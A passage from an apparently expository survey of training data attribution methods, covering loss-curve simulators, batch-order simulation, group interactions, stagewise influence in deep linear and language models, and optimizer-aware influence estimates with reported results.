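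The full simulator was much weaker for fully tuned T5-LMA, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.57. On COPA, a version with multipliers but no offsets reached 0.67 for this model. Guu and colleagues do not explain the differences between settings.

Unlike the LDS, these correlations compare different queries within one run. Each query has its own simulator, fitted to that query's past losses, so the simulators could score well only because some queries end with a high loss in every run. Comparing the simulators with each query's average loss curve from past runs would show how much of the score comes from this, but the published comparisons are only with TracIn and simplified versions of the simulator. The held-out runs also differ from the earlier ones in many examples, so they don't isolate the effect of any one example.

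### Extending the simulator to new examples

An example that appeared in none of the past runs has no multiplier or offset, so Simfluence can't simulate a run that includes it. *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GPTfluence, a simulator that calculates the two numbers from the text of the training example and the query.

A pretrained text encoder first turns each text into a vector. The simulator multiplies the two vectors by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results to get the multiplier, then does the same with different matrices to get the offset. Fitting changes only the matrices, so a single simulator can serve many queries. GPTfluence can also base each prediction on the losses from several earlier steps, but the main results use only the latest loss.

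Chai and colleagues tested GPTfluence on Pythia language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned a model on one task at a time, GPTfluence had a lower average error than Simfluence (0.015 compared with 0.026), but almost the same correlation (0.933 and 0.931). Its advantage was larger in instruction tuning, where each run mixed several tasks. For the model with 1 billion parameters, its average correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.74 for Simfluence.

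They then tried it on new data. This table covers fine-tuning on RTE and on WebNLG, a task that turns structured data into sentences.

| What was new | RTE, error | RTE, correlation | WebNLG, error | WebNLG, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Training examples | 0.35 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Queries | 0.35 | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

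With new training examples, the simulator's errors grew about tenfold on RTE and more than a hundredfold on WebNLG, though Chai and colleagues call this generalization robust. The correlation stayed near 0.9, and on RTE it was higher than with familiar examples. We would expect this if the correlation mostly reflects which queries are hard. For new queries, where the simulator had no past losses to learn from, the correlation was close to zero. In instruction tuning, new training examples alone reduced it to −0.08 on RTE and 0.36 on WebNLG.

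A test on mislabelled data also suggests that predicting loss curves is different from attributing them to training examples. Chai and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film reviews and ranked the examples by the multiplier each had on itself. Checking examples in this order found wrong labels about as quickly as checking at random, and slightly more slowly than TracIn. They report that correcting labels in this order still gave better test accuracy than either alternative, especially when they checked only a small part of the data.

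Once fitted, GPTfluence took 0.2 seconds per sample to make a prediction, compared with 153 seconds for TracIn. But collecting the data for all the experiments took 352 training runs. Recording the losses only every tenth step reduced the collection time by almost 90%, with errors comparable to Simfluence's.

### What a loss curve leaves out

Simfluence and GPTfluence track the query loss but not the model's parameters. This works only if recent losses and the next minibatch are enough to predict the next loss, and in the bus model they sometimes aren't. For the 6-minute query, θ = 4 and θ = 8 both give a loss of 2. A step on example A, the 8-minute delay, moves θ from 4 to 6 and lowers the loss to 0. But if θ is already 8, the step changes nothing and the loss stays at 2. The multiplier and offset fitted earlier predict a loss of 0.13 in both cases.

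Guu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator ignores the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the learning rate. It also can't represent the Paris example, because the effect of the second text depends on whether the model has already trained on the first, and the query loss may not show this. A fitted multiplier of 0.5 means the loss tends to halve after a step on an example, but it doesn't explain why, since it doesn't show which parameters changed or what the example and query have in common.

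The method is also limited by the amount of data it needs. Each example must appear at least twice in the recorded runs to determine its two numbers. The fitting runs used each example about 51 times on average for COPA and RTE, and 20 times for Winogrande. Each query also needs its own simulator, so 100 Winogrande queries would require 307,200 fitted numbers. The repeated runs are feasible when fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, but repeating the original training of a large language model 20 times is not.

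Even with enough runs, an example's effect may not be stable enough to learn. Lee and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and ranked the same blocks of training text by their influence in different runs. When the random seed, batch size or optimizer changed, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09), though patterns for whole types of data, such as worked examples, repeated across runs. This doesn't contradict the Simfluence results, which came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning runs all start from the same pretrained model, which may make individual effects more consistent. But it makes the method less promising for pretraining.

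A loss curve can also be predictable without information about individual examples. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and asked language models to predict the rest of each curve from its first 20%, the run's settings, a description and the code. A forecast scored 0 if it repeated the last value and 1 if it was perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, while LC-PFN, which extrapolates the curve with no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. The gap was much larger on noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, where the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter scored 0.13. Since the early part of a loss curve predicts much of the rest, an accurate simulated curve is weak evidence that the simulator has credited the right examples.

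### Simulating a new order from one run

A simulator can instead track the parameters. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents FUT, a method that predicts the result of training on the same batches in a different order. It derives its predictions from one recorded run, so it doesn't need to be fitted to many runs.

1. Train the model once and save the parameters at every step.
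2. For each saved set of parameters and each batch, calculate the update that the Adam optimizer would make and how that update would change if the parameters moved slightly.
3. Simulate the new order from the same starting point. At each step, take the stored update for the next batch and correct it for the difference between the simulated parameters and the recorded ones.

The correction in the third step is a linear approximation like the one in unrolling:

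new update ≈ stored update + (derivative of the update) × (simulated parameters − recorded parameters)

The result is an estimate of the final parameters, which can be tested on any query. Yang and colleagues compress the stored quantities, and a second version of FUT adds a curvature term.

The number of updates to calculate grows with the square of the number of batches, because each batch needs one at every saved point. A run of 256 batches requires 65,536 updates, and one of 10,000 batches would require 100 million. Once these are calculated, predicting the result of a new batch order takes little computation. For 1,000 orders, FUT was up to 132.6 times faster than retraining.

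Yang and colleagues trained a language model with 636 million parameters on Wikipedia text, split into 8 to 256 batches. They compared predicted and actual perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for ten random orders of the batches. Their baseline picked a random number between the lowest and highest actual results. FUT reduced the baseline's error by 20% to 56%, and the version with curvature reduced it by 22% to 59%. This baseline is easy to beat, because guessing the midpoint every time would reduce the error by 25% if the actual results were spread evenly over their range.

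A more practical test was to use FUT's predictions to search for a good batch order, then train on it. With 256 batches, the best order found gave a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for a random order and 1.365 for the best of three existing methods. FUT can therefore find useful orders in short runs, but these experiments provide little evidence about its accuracy for individual examples, because they only reorder whole batches and never remove one.

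### Interactions within a group

Interactions can also be estimated from the finished model alone. Ordinary influence functions treat both the parameter shift and the resulting change in query loss as linear. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the linear estimate of the shift but take the curvature of the query loss into account:

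change in query loss ≈ g(q) · shift + ½ × shift · H(q) shift

H(q) is the Hessian of the query loss, and the shift is the sum of the shifts from removing each example separately. Multiplying out the last term gives a contribution for every pair of examples. When the query loss curves upwards, a pair's contribution is positive if the two shifts point in similar directions and negative if they oppose each other.

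Suppose the bus model predicts 5 minutes for a 6-minute query, so the loss is 0.5, and removing either of two similar examples would raise the prediction by 0.6. The ordinary method predicts that removing both will lower the loss by 1.2, which is more than the loss itself. With the curvature term, the predicted fall is 0.48. Because this loss is quadratic, that figure is exact if the shifts are right. Removing just one example lowers the loss by 0.42, so removing the second lowers it by only another 0.06.

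Heo and colleagues also show that, in a classifier, the sign of the interaction between two similar examples depends on whether their labels match. Examples with the same label are redundant, while examples with different labels complement each other because together they mark the boundary between the classes. In their image experiments, the strongest positive interactions were within a class, and the strongest negative ones were between similar-looking images from different classes.

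Heo and colleagues tested the estimates by removing groups of similar examples and retraining from scratch. Across six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, the new estimate always had a higher rank correlation with the actual effects than ordinary influence functions, by as much as 0.67. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Heo and colleagues chose groups of similar examples because additive methods are known to do poorly on them, so the advantage could be smaller for random groups.

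The method still adds up the parameter shifts, so it misses some kinds of redundancy. If removing one of two copies barely moves the parameters because the other copy keeps them in place, the sum underestimates the shift from removing both. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues corrects the shift instead, but it was unstable in these tests. Adding it to the new estimate either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

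Accounting for redundancy also changed which data the method selected for training. For each of seven tasks, Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The average score was 66.9 with the interaction term, 63.0 with random selection and 57.3 with ordinary influence functions. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, ordinary influence functions chose examples from only a few of the ten classes when the selection was small. Each image may have looked valuable on its own, but a network can't learn to recognise digits missing from its training set.

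## How an example's influence changes during training

Networks learn some things before others, and the same training example can improve a network's prediction on a query at one stage and worsen it at the next. Simfluence, however, gives each example two fixed numbers for the whole run. One type of network is simple enough to solve exactly, and the solution shows how an example's effect can reverse.

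### A network that learns in stages

A deep linear network passes its input through two or more layers of weights with no nonlinear functions between them. It can represent only what a single layer can, but it learns differently. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes such networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the whole course of training for these networks when they start with small weights.

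The smallest case has one weight, a, from the input to a hidden unit and another, b, from the hidden unit to the output. Training has to bring their product, u = ab, to a target strength, s. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight, so both change slowly while both are small. If they start out equal, each pass through the data changes u by about

change in u ≈ 2η × u × (s − u)

The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. If it starts at a small value u₀, it reaches half of s after about

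ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2ηs) passes

Larger networks follow the same equation for each mode if the inputs are uncorrelated. A mode is a pattern that links a group of inputs to a group of outputs, and s measures how strongly the data follow it. The network therefore learns strong modes faster than weak ones.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applied this to networks that learn the properties of living things. Here is a smaller version of the paper's data.

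| | Can move | Can fly | Can swim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These data have two modes. One contains what the two animals have in common and has a strength of 1.73, and the other contains the difference between them and has a strength of 1. With η = 0.001 and u₀ = 0.001, the network half-learns the first after about 2,150 passes and the second after about 3,450. In between, it has learned that salmon can move but does not yet fully distinguish them from canaries. After 2,500 passes, its output for "salmon can fly" is 0.32, when it should be 0.

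Without the canary, the data have a single mode with a strength of 1.41, which the network half-learns after about 2,560 passes. The table compares the loss on the salmon (half the squared error) with and without the canary in the training data.

| Passes | Loss with canary | Loss without canary | Effect of the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.69 | Helps |
| 2,500 | 0.23 | 0.30 | Helps |
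| 3,000 | 0.13 | 0.05 | Hurts |
| 3,500 | 0.06 | 0.00 | Hurts |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Almost none |

The canary helps at first because it strengthens the shared mode, so the network learns sooner that salmon can move. Later it hurts because the network also has to learn the difference between the two animals, which takes longer. By the end of training, the network fits the salmon perfectly with or without the canary, so measuring influence only on the finished network would show no effect.

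These stages come from the network's depth. In a single-layer network, all modes would reach half strength after about 690 passes, and training on the canary would never affect what the network learns about the salmon, because each animal would have its own weights. Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that nonlinear networks followed similar learning curves on a task with nested categories, but they warn that this similarity probably depends on the task.

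### Stagewise attribution

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that influence should change in this way whenever a network learns in stages. Their argument comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. In an ordinary statistical model, one parameter setting fits best, and the range of plausible settings narrows smoothly around it as data accumulate. In a neural network, many settings give the same predictions, so the theory compares whole regions of settings. It gives each region a score, and the region with the lowest score dominates:

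score ≈ n × L + c × ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average loss in the region, and c measures how complex the region's solution is. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 2, while a more detailed one has a loss of 0.48 and a complexity of 10. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores 514 and the detailed one 549, so the simple one dominates. With 10,000 examples, the scores are 5,018 and 4,892, so the detailed one dominates. The switch is abrupt because a region's probability falls exponentially as its score rises.

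The theory describes an idealized learner that weighs every possible parameter setting, whereas SGD follows a single path. Lee, Smith and colleagues call the link between this learner and SGD the main theoretical gap in their work. The theory therefore suggests what to look for in real training runs, but doesn't prove that the same effects will occur there.

Ordinary influence functions are a poor tool for this search because they assume that training has reached a minimum. Lee, Smith and colleagues instead use the Bayesian influence function, which considers many parameter settings around a checkpoint:

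Bayesian influence = −covariance(loss on the example, loss on the query)

Giving an example more weight makes parameter settings with a low loss on that example more probable. If these settings also tend to have a low loss on the query, the covariance between the two losses is positive and the example helps. The covariance can be estimated by starting from a checkpoint and taking many small gradient steps, with random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. It is then calculated from the losses recorded at each step. This method doesn't require an inverse Hessian, and it works at any checkpoint. Unlike EK-FAC, it needs no upfront computation, but it takes more computation per query.

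When a network is switching between two regions, the covariance has two parts. One is the average covariance within each region. The other comes from the differences between them:

p × (1 − p) × (difference in the example's loss) × (difference in the query's loss)

Here p is the probability of the new region. Suppose the covariance within each region is 0.2, so the example normally helps. Suppose also that the new region lowers the example's loss by 2 and raises the query's loss by 1. When p is 0.01, the second part is only −0.02 and the total is 0.18. When p is 0.5, the second part is −0.5 and the total is −0.3, so the example hurts. When p reaches 0.99, the total returns to 0.18. Influence can therefore peak or change sign during a switch, most strongly for examples on which the two regions differ most.

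### Testing the theory on a small hierarchy

Lee, Smith and colleagues tested these predictions on a deep linear network that learned 15 properties of eight plants and animals. Training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, then hurt its performance on "sparrow" while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. The influence of "dog" on "cat" and on "penguin" was the same early on and diverged later. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of two groups began to separate.

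They compared these results with an exact formula based on the growth equation above and with the losses throughout training of a network trained without "dog". All three showed the same pattern. The agreement with retraining is partly by design, because they chose the sampling settings that matched retraining best, but the formula has no such settings.

Another experiment removed "dog" for only 100 passes at a time, starting at different points in training. The loss on "cat" fell most when the removal came around pass 6,000 and rose most when it came around pass 3,000. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier. The results add up the changes in loss during each removal, so they show when removing "dog" had an immediate effect, but not whether a brief removal changed the finished network.

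Unrolling adds up an example's contributions during training into one effect on the finished model. Lee, Smith and colleagues point out that an example could help at one stage and harm at another, and that these effects could cancel in the total. The total could still correctly predict the result of removing the example, but it wouldn't show what the example did at each stage.

### Stages in language models

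They then measured influence between individual tokens in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. They sorted tokens into groups such as opening brackets, closing brackets, word endings and induction patterns. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that appears again later in the same text. For instance, if a text has already mentioned "Lake Como", a model can complete the next "Lake" with "Como" by copying.

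Very early in training, training on opening brackets improved the model's predictions of closing brackets, and vice versa, but it soon began to make them worse as the model learned to tell the two apart. Induction tokens are those the model can predict by copying from earlier in the text. From about step 128 to about step 30,000, training on some induction tokens increasingly improved predictions of others, and then the effect weakened. This timing roughly matches when earlier research found the circuit for this kind of copying in Pythia models.

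The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the change in detail, so Lee, Smith and colleagues trained their own version of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. Influence between repeated sections rose sharply when individual attention heads began to copy earlier text, while influence between other sections hardly changed.

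Finally, they intervened in the training of a model with 3 million parameters. In separate runs, they gave induction tokens four times their normal weight for 500 steps, starting at different times. Every run had the same initial parameters and data order.

| Start of the extra weight | Effect on copying |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed it or prevented it from becoming stable |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in when it developed |
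| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Brought it forward, in the best case from about step 7,000 to step 5,000 |

The same data can speed up or delay a skill, depending on when the model trains on it. The Bayesian influence function measured on the ordinary run was consistent with this, since induction tokens interfered with one another early on and helped one another later. The researchers also changed the training and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than a changing influence score. However, the model was very small, and there seems to have been only one run for each starting time.

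### Data value embeddings

The Bayesian influence function measures how much each example influences the model at each checkpoint. Wang, Song and colleagues study which parts of training have a lasting effect on the finished model. They use trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which removes an example from a single update.

They put everything in the unrolled estimate except the query gradient into one vector for each use of an example, which they call its data value embedding:

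embedding(i) = (I − ηH at the last step) × … × (I − ηH at step k+1) × η × g(i)

The dot product of this vector with a query's gradient at the final parameters estimates the example's influence on that query. The formula does not divide by the batch size because their version of SGD sums the gradients in a minibatch instead of averaging them.

To avoid calculating each Hessian, they approximate it from the gradients of the examples in that step's minibatch. The formula then becomes a recurrence that runs backward from the end of training:

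embedding(i) = η × [g(i) − sum of (g(z) · g(i)) × embedding(z), over all later examples z]

Suppose η is 0.5, an early example has gradient (1, 1) and the last example has gradient (1, 0). The last example's embedding is 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0), since no example comes after it. The dot product of the two gradients is 1, so the early example's embedding is 0.5 × [(1, 1) − (0.5, 0)] = (0.25, 0.5). The later example has halved the early one's effect along the first coordinate and left the second unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe a text about quantum computing that loses influence if the model later trains on many similar texts, but keeps more of it if such texts are rare.

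As the algorithm goes backward, it keeps a running matrix that combines the embeddings and gradients of all later examples. It multiplies each new gradient by this matrix, so it doesn't have to compare every pair of examples. It needs each example's gradient from the moment the model trained on it. Wang and colleagues save these gradients in compressed form during training and calculate a separate embedding for each layer. When they trained the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, the stored vectors took up 171 gigabytes. Processing the examples was 16 times faster than with LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions that must recompute every gradient on the finished model. If nobody saved the gradients during training, checkpoints allow only a rougher version of this calculation.

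The estimates were tested on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST for 10 epochs, by removing each of 100 images and replaying the run. Their rank correlation with the true effects was 0.82 when an image was removed from the last epoch only and 0.68 when it was removed from every epoch.

### Which parts of training have lasting effects

Wang and colleagues divided each minibatch's influence on the finished Pythia-410M by the learning rate at that step, and found three phases:

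1. During roughly the first 2,000 steps, influence was very high.
2. It then fell and stayed low through the early and middle part of training.
3. Later it rose gradually, so that the later an example appeared, the more influence it had.

One explanation for the first phase is that gradients start large and then shrink quickly. In the approximation behind this explanation, small gradients also mean low curvature, so later steps do little to reverse the early changes. In the second phase, gradients are about the same size as later ones, but many steps follow and reduce their effect. Examples in the third phase have fewer steps after them, so their effect is reduced less.

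Because of this, when the query is itself a training text, another text can rank as more influential. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and used one of the training texts, about a military video game, as the query. After the second and third epochs, the text itself had the most influence, as expected. But after the first epoch, a text about the history of war ranked higher, because the model had trained on the query text during the low-influence phase.

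The three phases also appeared when GPT-2 was trained from scratch, but not always when training started from a pretrained GPT-2. The late rise was absent when the pretrained model was trained further on the Pile, but appeared when it was trained for three epochs on a smaller dataset, possibly because the model was overfitting.

In a separate experiment, they trained Pythia-410M on batches chosen to have gradients similar to those of validation data. Choosing batches this way only before step 2,000 and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing it throughout. This supports the idea that the choice of data matters less in the middle of training, at least with this selection method.

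### Four patterns of influence

*Dynamic Influence Tracker* (Xu and Wu, 2025) extends unrolling to any part of a training run. It estimates the effect that leaving out an example has by the start of a chosen period and by its end, then subtracts the first estimate from the second. If leaving out the example raises the query loss by 0.3 at the start and 0.5 at the end, its influence during that period is 0.2.

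They first measured influence directly, by leaving each of 256 random examples out of one epoch at a time and recording how the loss changed. They sorted the resulting series of values, one series per example, into four patterns: stable, early (important at first, then less so), late and highly fluctuating. They also used the tracker to rank examples by their influence early and late in training, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. The table shows their results for logistic regression and a small neural network.

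| Model and data | Stable | Early | Late | Fluctuating | Early and late rankings (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 65% | 12% | 20% | 3% | 0.62 |
| Network, Adult | 98% | <1% | 1% | <1% | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression, 20Newsgroups | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 0.78 |
| Network, 20Newsgroups | 79% | 8% | 11% | 1% | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 80% | 1% | 11% | 8% | 0.15 |
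| Network, MNIST | 67% | 10% | 21% | 3% | 0.18 |

Xu and Wu describe the correlation between early and late influence as weak. That is true for MNIST, but the rankings for 20Newsgroups agree fairly well. Most examples are also stable in every case.

The logistic regression results are a reason to be careful about inferring stages of training from changes in influence. Logistic regression has no hidden layers and a loss with a single minimum, so it can't go through the stages of a deep linear network. Yet its early and late influence rankings on MNIST differ about as much as those of the neural network. One possible reason is that any model trained by gradient descent fits steep directions of the loss before flat ones, so different examples can matter at different times even when training is smooth.

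The timing can still be useful for finding mislabeled data. Xu and Wu flipped the labels of 51 images in a set of handwritten 1s and 7s and trained a convolutional network on it. The 51 images with the most harmful influence included, on average, 48.7 of the mislabeled ones when scored on the last epoch and 41.5 when scored on the first. For logistic regression, the first epoch gave the better result, with 47.9 compared with 42.9 for the last.

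### Separating stages from step sizes

A score based on gradients can change even when the relationship between two examples doesn't. Suppose the gradients of an example and a query are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so their dot product is 4. If both gradients later shrink to a tenth of their size, the dot product falls to 0.04, although neither gradient has changed direction. If the learning rate has also halved, the estimated effect of a step is 1/200 of what it was.

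Wang and colleagues remove one source of this problem by dividing each score by the learning rate. But the result is influence per unit of learning rate, which can misrepresent an example's actual effect. Their learning rate rises from almost zero over the first 2,000 steps, which is also the high-influence phase. If it rises linearly, the learning rate at step 100 is one-twentieth of that at step 2,000. An example at step 100 could then have ten times the score of one at step 2,000 but only half the actual effect. The learning rate also falls later in training, so the late rise in scores may reflect a smaller rise in actual effect, or none.

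Dividing by the learning rate doesn't correct for gradient size either. Wang and colleagues used the formula for SGD on models trained with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Large early gradients therefore don't cause proportionally large updates, although the paper's explanation for the first phase assumes they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only a substitute for one designed for AdamW.

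Xu and Wu use a different correction when sorting examples into patterns. The effect of any single example shrinks as training converges, so they rescale the values within each epoch so that every epoch has the same average and spread. This removes the overall decline, but each rescaled value also depends on the other examples. An example whose effect stays at 0.2 moves from above average to below average if the average rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

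In their language-model experiments, Lee, Smith and colleagues use the correlation between losses instead of the covariance, so an overall change in the size of the losses doesn't affect the score. They also compare against the random sequences without repetition. A change in learning rate or overall gradient size should have affected those sequences too, but only the influence between repeated sections rose.

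Changes of sign are harder to explain by step size. A smaller learning rate or gradient length can bring a score close to zero but can't make a helpful example harmful. Retraining confirmed the changes of sign in the network with eight plants and animals. Step size also can't easily explain why extra weight on induction tokens delayed copying at one time and brought it forward at another, since a smaller step should only weaken the same effect.

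The three phases in Pythia-410M haven't been checked in a comparable way. One check would be to remove the same text at different points in training, replay the rest of the run with AdamW, and compare the actual changes in the final loss. The same test would help check the estimates in *MathaMAGICal*, which suggest that influence shifts between types of training data as a model learns arithmetic.

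## How well the estimates predict retraining

An attribution score predicts the result of a training run that never took place, so the most direct test is to carry out that run. Looking through the top-ranked examples is a poor substitute. Lee and colleagues found that a simple gradient score predicted the results of retraining little better than chance, even though it plausibly rated arithmetic texts as helpful for arithmetic problems and web pages as harmful.

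The simplest test is to remove one example and retrain, but random variation between runs can easily hide the effect. Suppose removal raises the loss on a query by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 because the initial parameters and data order differ. We would learn almost nothing from comparing one run with the example to one without it. To reduce the standard error of the difference in mean loss to half the effect, we would need 3,200 runs of each kind.

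The effect of removing an example can itself also vary between training runs. *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) studies this variation. The distributional approach of Mlodozeniec and colleagues treats a trained model as a random draw, so an example's influence has a distribution too. For example, removing an example might change the loss by +0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the changes are normally distributed, removal raises the loss in 54% of runs and lowers it in the other 46%. A method that perfectly described the effect in one run could then be almost useless for predicting the effect in the next.

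Researchers reduce the noise by removing many examples at once, as in the LDS, or by repeating a run with the same initial parameters and data order. The effects are so small that even an exact repeat needs care. Before measuring these effects, Liu and colleagues turned off dropout (the random disabling of units during training) and stopped using a faster, less precise number format. The smallest typical change that Lee and colleagues report is 0.000006, about six times the precision of their loss measurements.

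### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues tested attribution against trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which drops an example from one update and replays the rest of the run. They divided the errors into three types. The attribution formula may not match the training procedure, most importantly when it assumes SGD but the model was trained with AdamW. It may match the procedure but still be wrong because it treats small changes as linear. Rounding and small differences in how GPUs order their calculations also affect both the estimate and the retraining.

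To correct the first error, they developed AdamW-influence, which follows an example's effect through AdamW's two running averages, m and v, as well as through the parameters. At the step that leaves out example i, the averages shift by

Δm = −(1 − β₁) × g(i) / B

Δv ≈ −2(1 − β₂) × g × g(i) / B

Here g is the gradient of the whole minibatch and B is its size. The shifted averages then move the parameters. At every later step, the shift in the parameters, Δθ, changes the gradient by about H × Δθ, and all three shifts carry forward:

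new Δm ≈ β₁ × Δm + (1 − β₁) × H Δθ

new Δv ≈ β₂ × Δv + 2(1 − β₂) × g × H Δθ

new Δθ ≈ (1 − ηλ) × Δθ − η × [new Δm / √v − m × new Δv / (2v√v)]

λ is the strength of weight decay, and these versions leave out some small corrections. The operations on m, v and g apply to each parameter separately.

The running average spreads an example's effect over several steps. Suppose β₁ is 0.9, η is 0.01, v stays at 1 and the loss has no curvature. Leaving out an example whose gradient is 1 lowers m by 0.1, so θ ends the step 0.001 higher. At the next step m is still 0.09 lower, which adds another 0.0009. The shift reaches 0.0065 after ten steps and eventually approaches 0.01. An SGD formula would put the whole 0.01 in the first step, so it would overstate the effect of examples used just before the end of training.

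Dividing by √v can also change which example matters more. Suppose two parameters have √v of 0.1 and 2, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Under SGD, an example with gradient (0, 1) has ten times the immediate effect of one with gradient (0.1, 0). Under AdamW, the second example has twice the effect of the first, because AdamW moves the parameter it acts on much further per unit of gradient.

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but for one query at a time. AdamW-influence approximates H from the training gradients, as data value embeddings do, and produces vectors that work for any number of queries. It takes about three times the memory and computation of the SGD version. For larger models, Deng and colleagues run it on random subsets of the parameters and average the results. The SGD version compresses the gradients by random projection, but AdamW-influence can't, because projection mixes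 parameters together and AdamW scales each one separately.

### Correlations at different learning rates

The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects for models trained with AdamW. The SGD formula is the data value embedding method. The two MNIST networks trained for one epoch on 4,992 images, GPT-2 for three epochs on 512 passages from Wikipedia, and Llama 3.2-1B for one epoch on 512 instructions.

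| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
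| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer helped in every row. When Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST networks with SGD instead, the SGD formula did much better (for the fully connected network at 10⁻³, 0.707 against 0.047). AdamW-influence is therefore better only for models trained with AdamW.

The learning rate matters at least as much. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 78 steps on MNIST at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ could move it by only about 0.0008. A linear approximation should work well over such a short distance, but the network also learns less. Even the corrected estimates were poor at 10⁻³, the rate Deng and colleagues chose when they used these networks to test data selection.

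The learning rate in the Llama runs may never have reached the values listed in the table. It was set to rise gradually over the first 100 steps, but 512 examples in batches of eight make only 64 steps.

### Errors that build up over the remaining steps

Once the formula matched the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error on MNIST came from estimating the parameter shift linearly. Deng and colleagues derive the approximate size of the new error in each parameter at each step:

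η × [|Δθ|² / √v + (H Δθ)² / v]

Doubling the shift therefore quadruples the error added at that step. Later steps carry the error forward along with the shift, so errors have more time to accumulate for an example used early in training than for one used near the end. For the last few steps of the MNIST runs, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within each minibatch almost perfectly, even at a learning rate of 10⁻³.

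Longer training had a similar effect on GPT-2. With 512 passages of 256 tokens, the correlation was 0.672 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 0.810 at 10⁻⁵. Doubling the number of passages, and therefore steps, reduced the correlation to 0.327 at the higher rate but only to 0.785 at the lower one. A low learning rate can thus offset the effect of a longer run, at least one of 96 steps.

The error formula can also flag unreliable scores without retraining. Across all 4,992 MNIST examples, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. Deng and colleagues haven't tested it on a language model.

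The error left after these corrections was small. It includes both hardware effects and any remaining nonlinear effects, so the experiment gives only a rough upper limit on the hardware error for these small networks.

### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

Those runs all lasted fewer than 100 steps. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models that they trained from scratch for tens of thousands of steps. The models had 86 million or 152 million parameters and learned from a mixture of web text and generated arithmetic.

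The arithmetic came in four forms, or families:

- Worked examples start from a number, apply two operations in turn and give each result, in the same format as the test.
- Verbal procedures describe the same kind of calculation in words.
- Code traces write it as lines of a program.
- Primitive facts give single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176, without chaining them.

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test consisted of 200 problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. Models trained without the arithmetic data solved none. The main 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 by a third of the way through training.

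Lee and colleagues gave each block of 512 training tokens a score for its effect on the loss on the test answers. Their first attempt covered a full run of the smaller model, which took 30,518 steps. As MAGIC worked backwards, the gradient it carried grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Compounding turns this into an enormous number:

| Growth per step | After 100 steps | After 400 steps | After 30,518 steps | Steps to overflow |
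|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | × 1.5 | × 4.9 | × 10⁵³ | about 22,200 |
| 0.5% | × 1.6 | × 7.4 | × 10⁶⁶ | about 17,800 |

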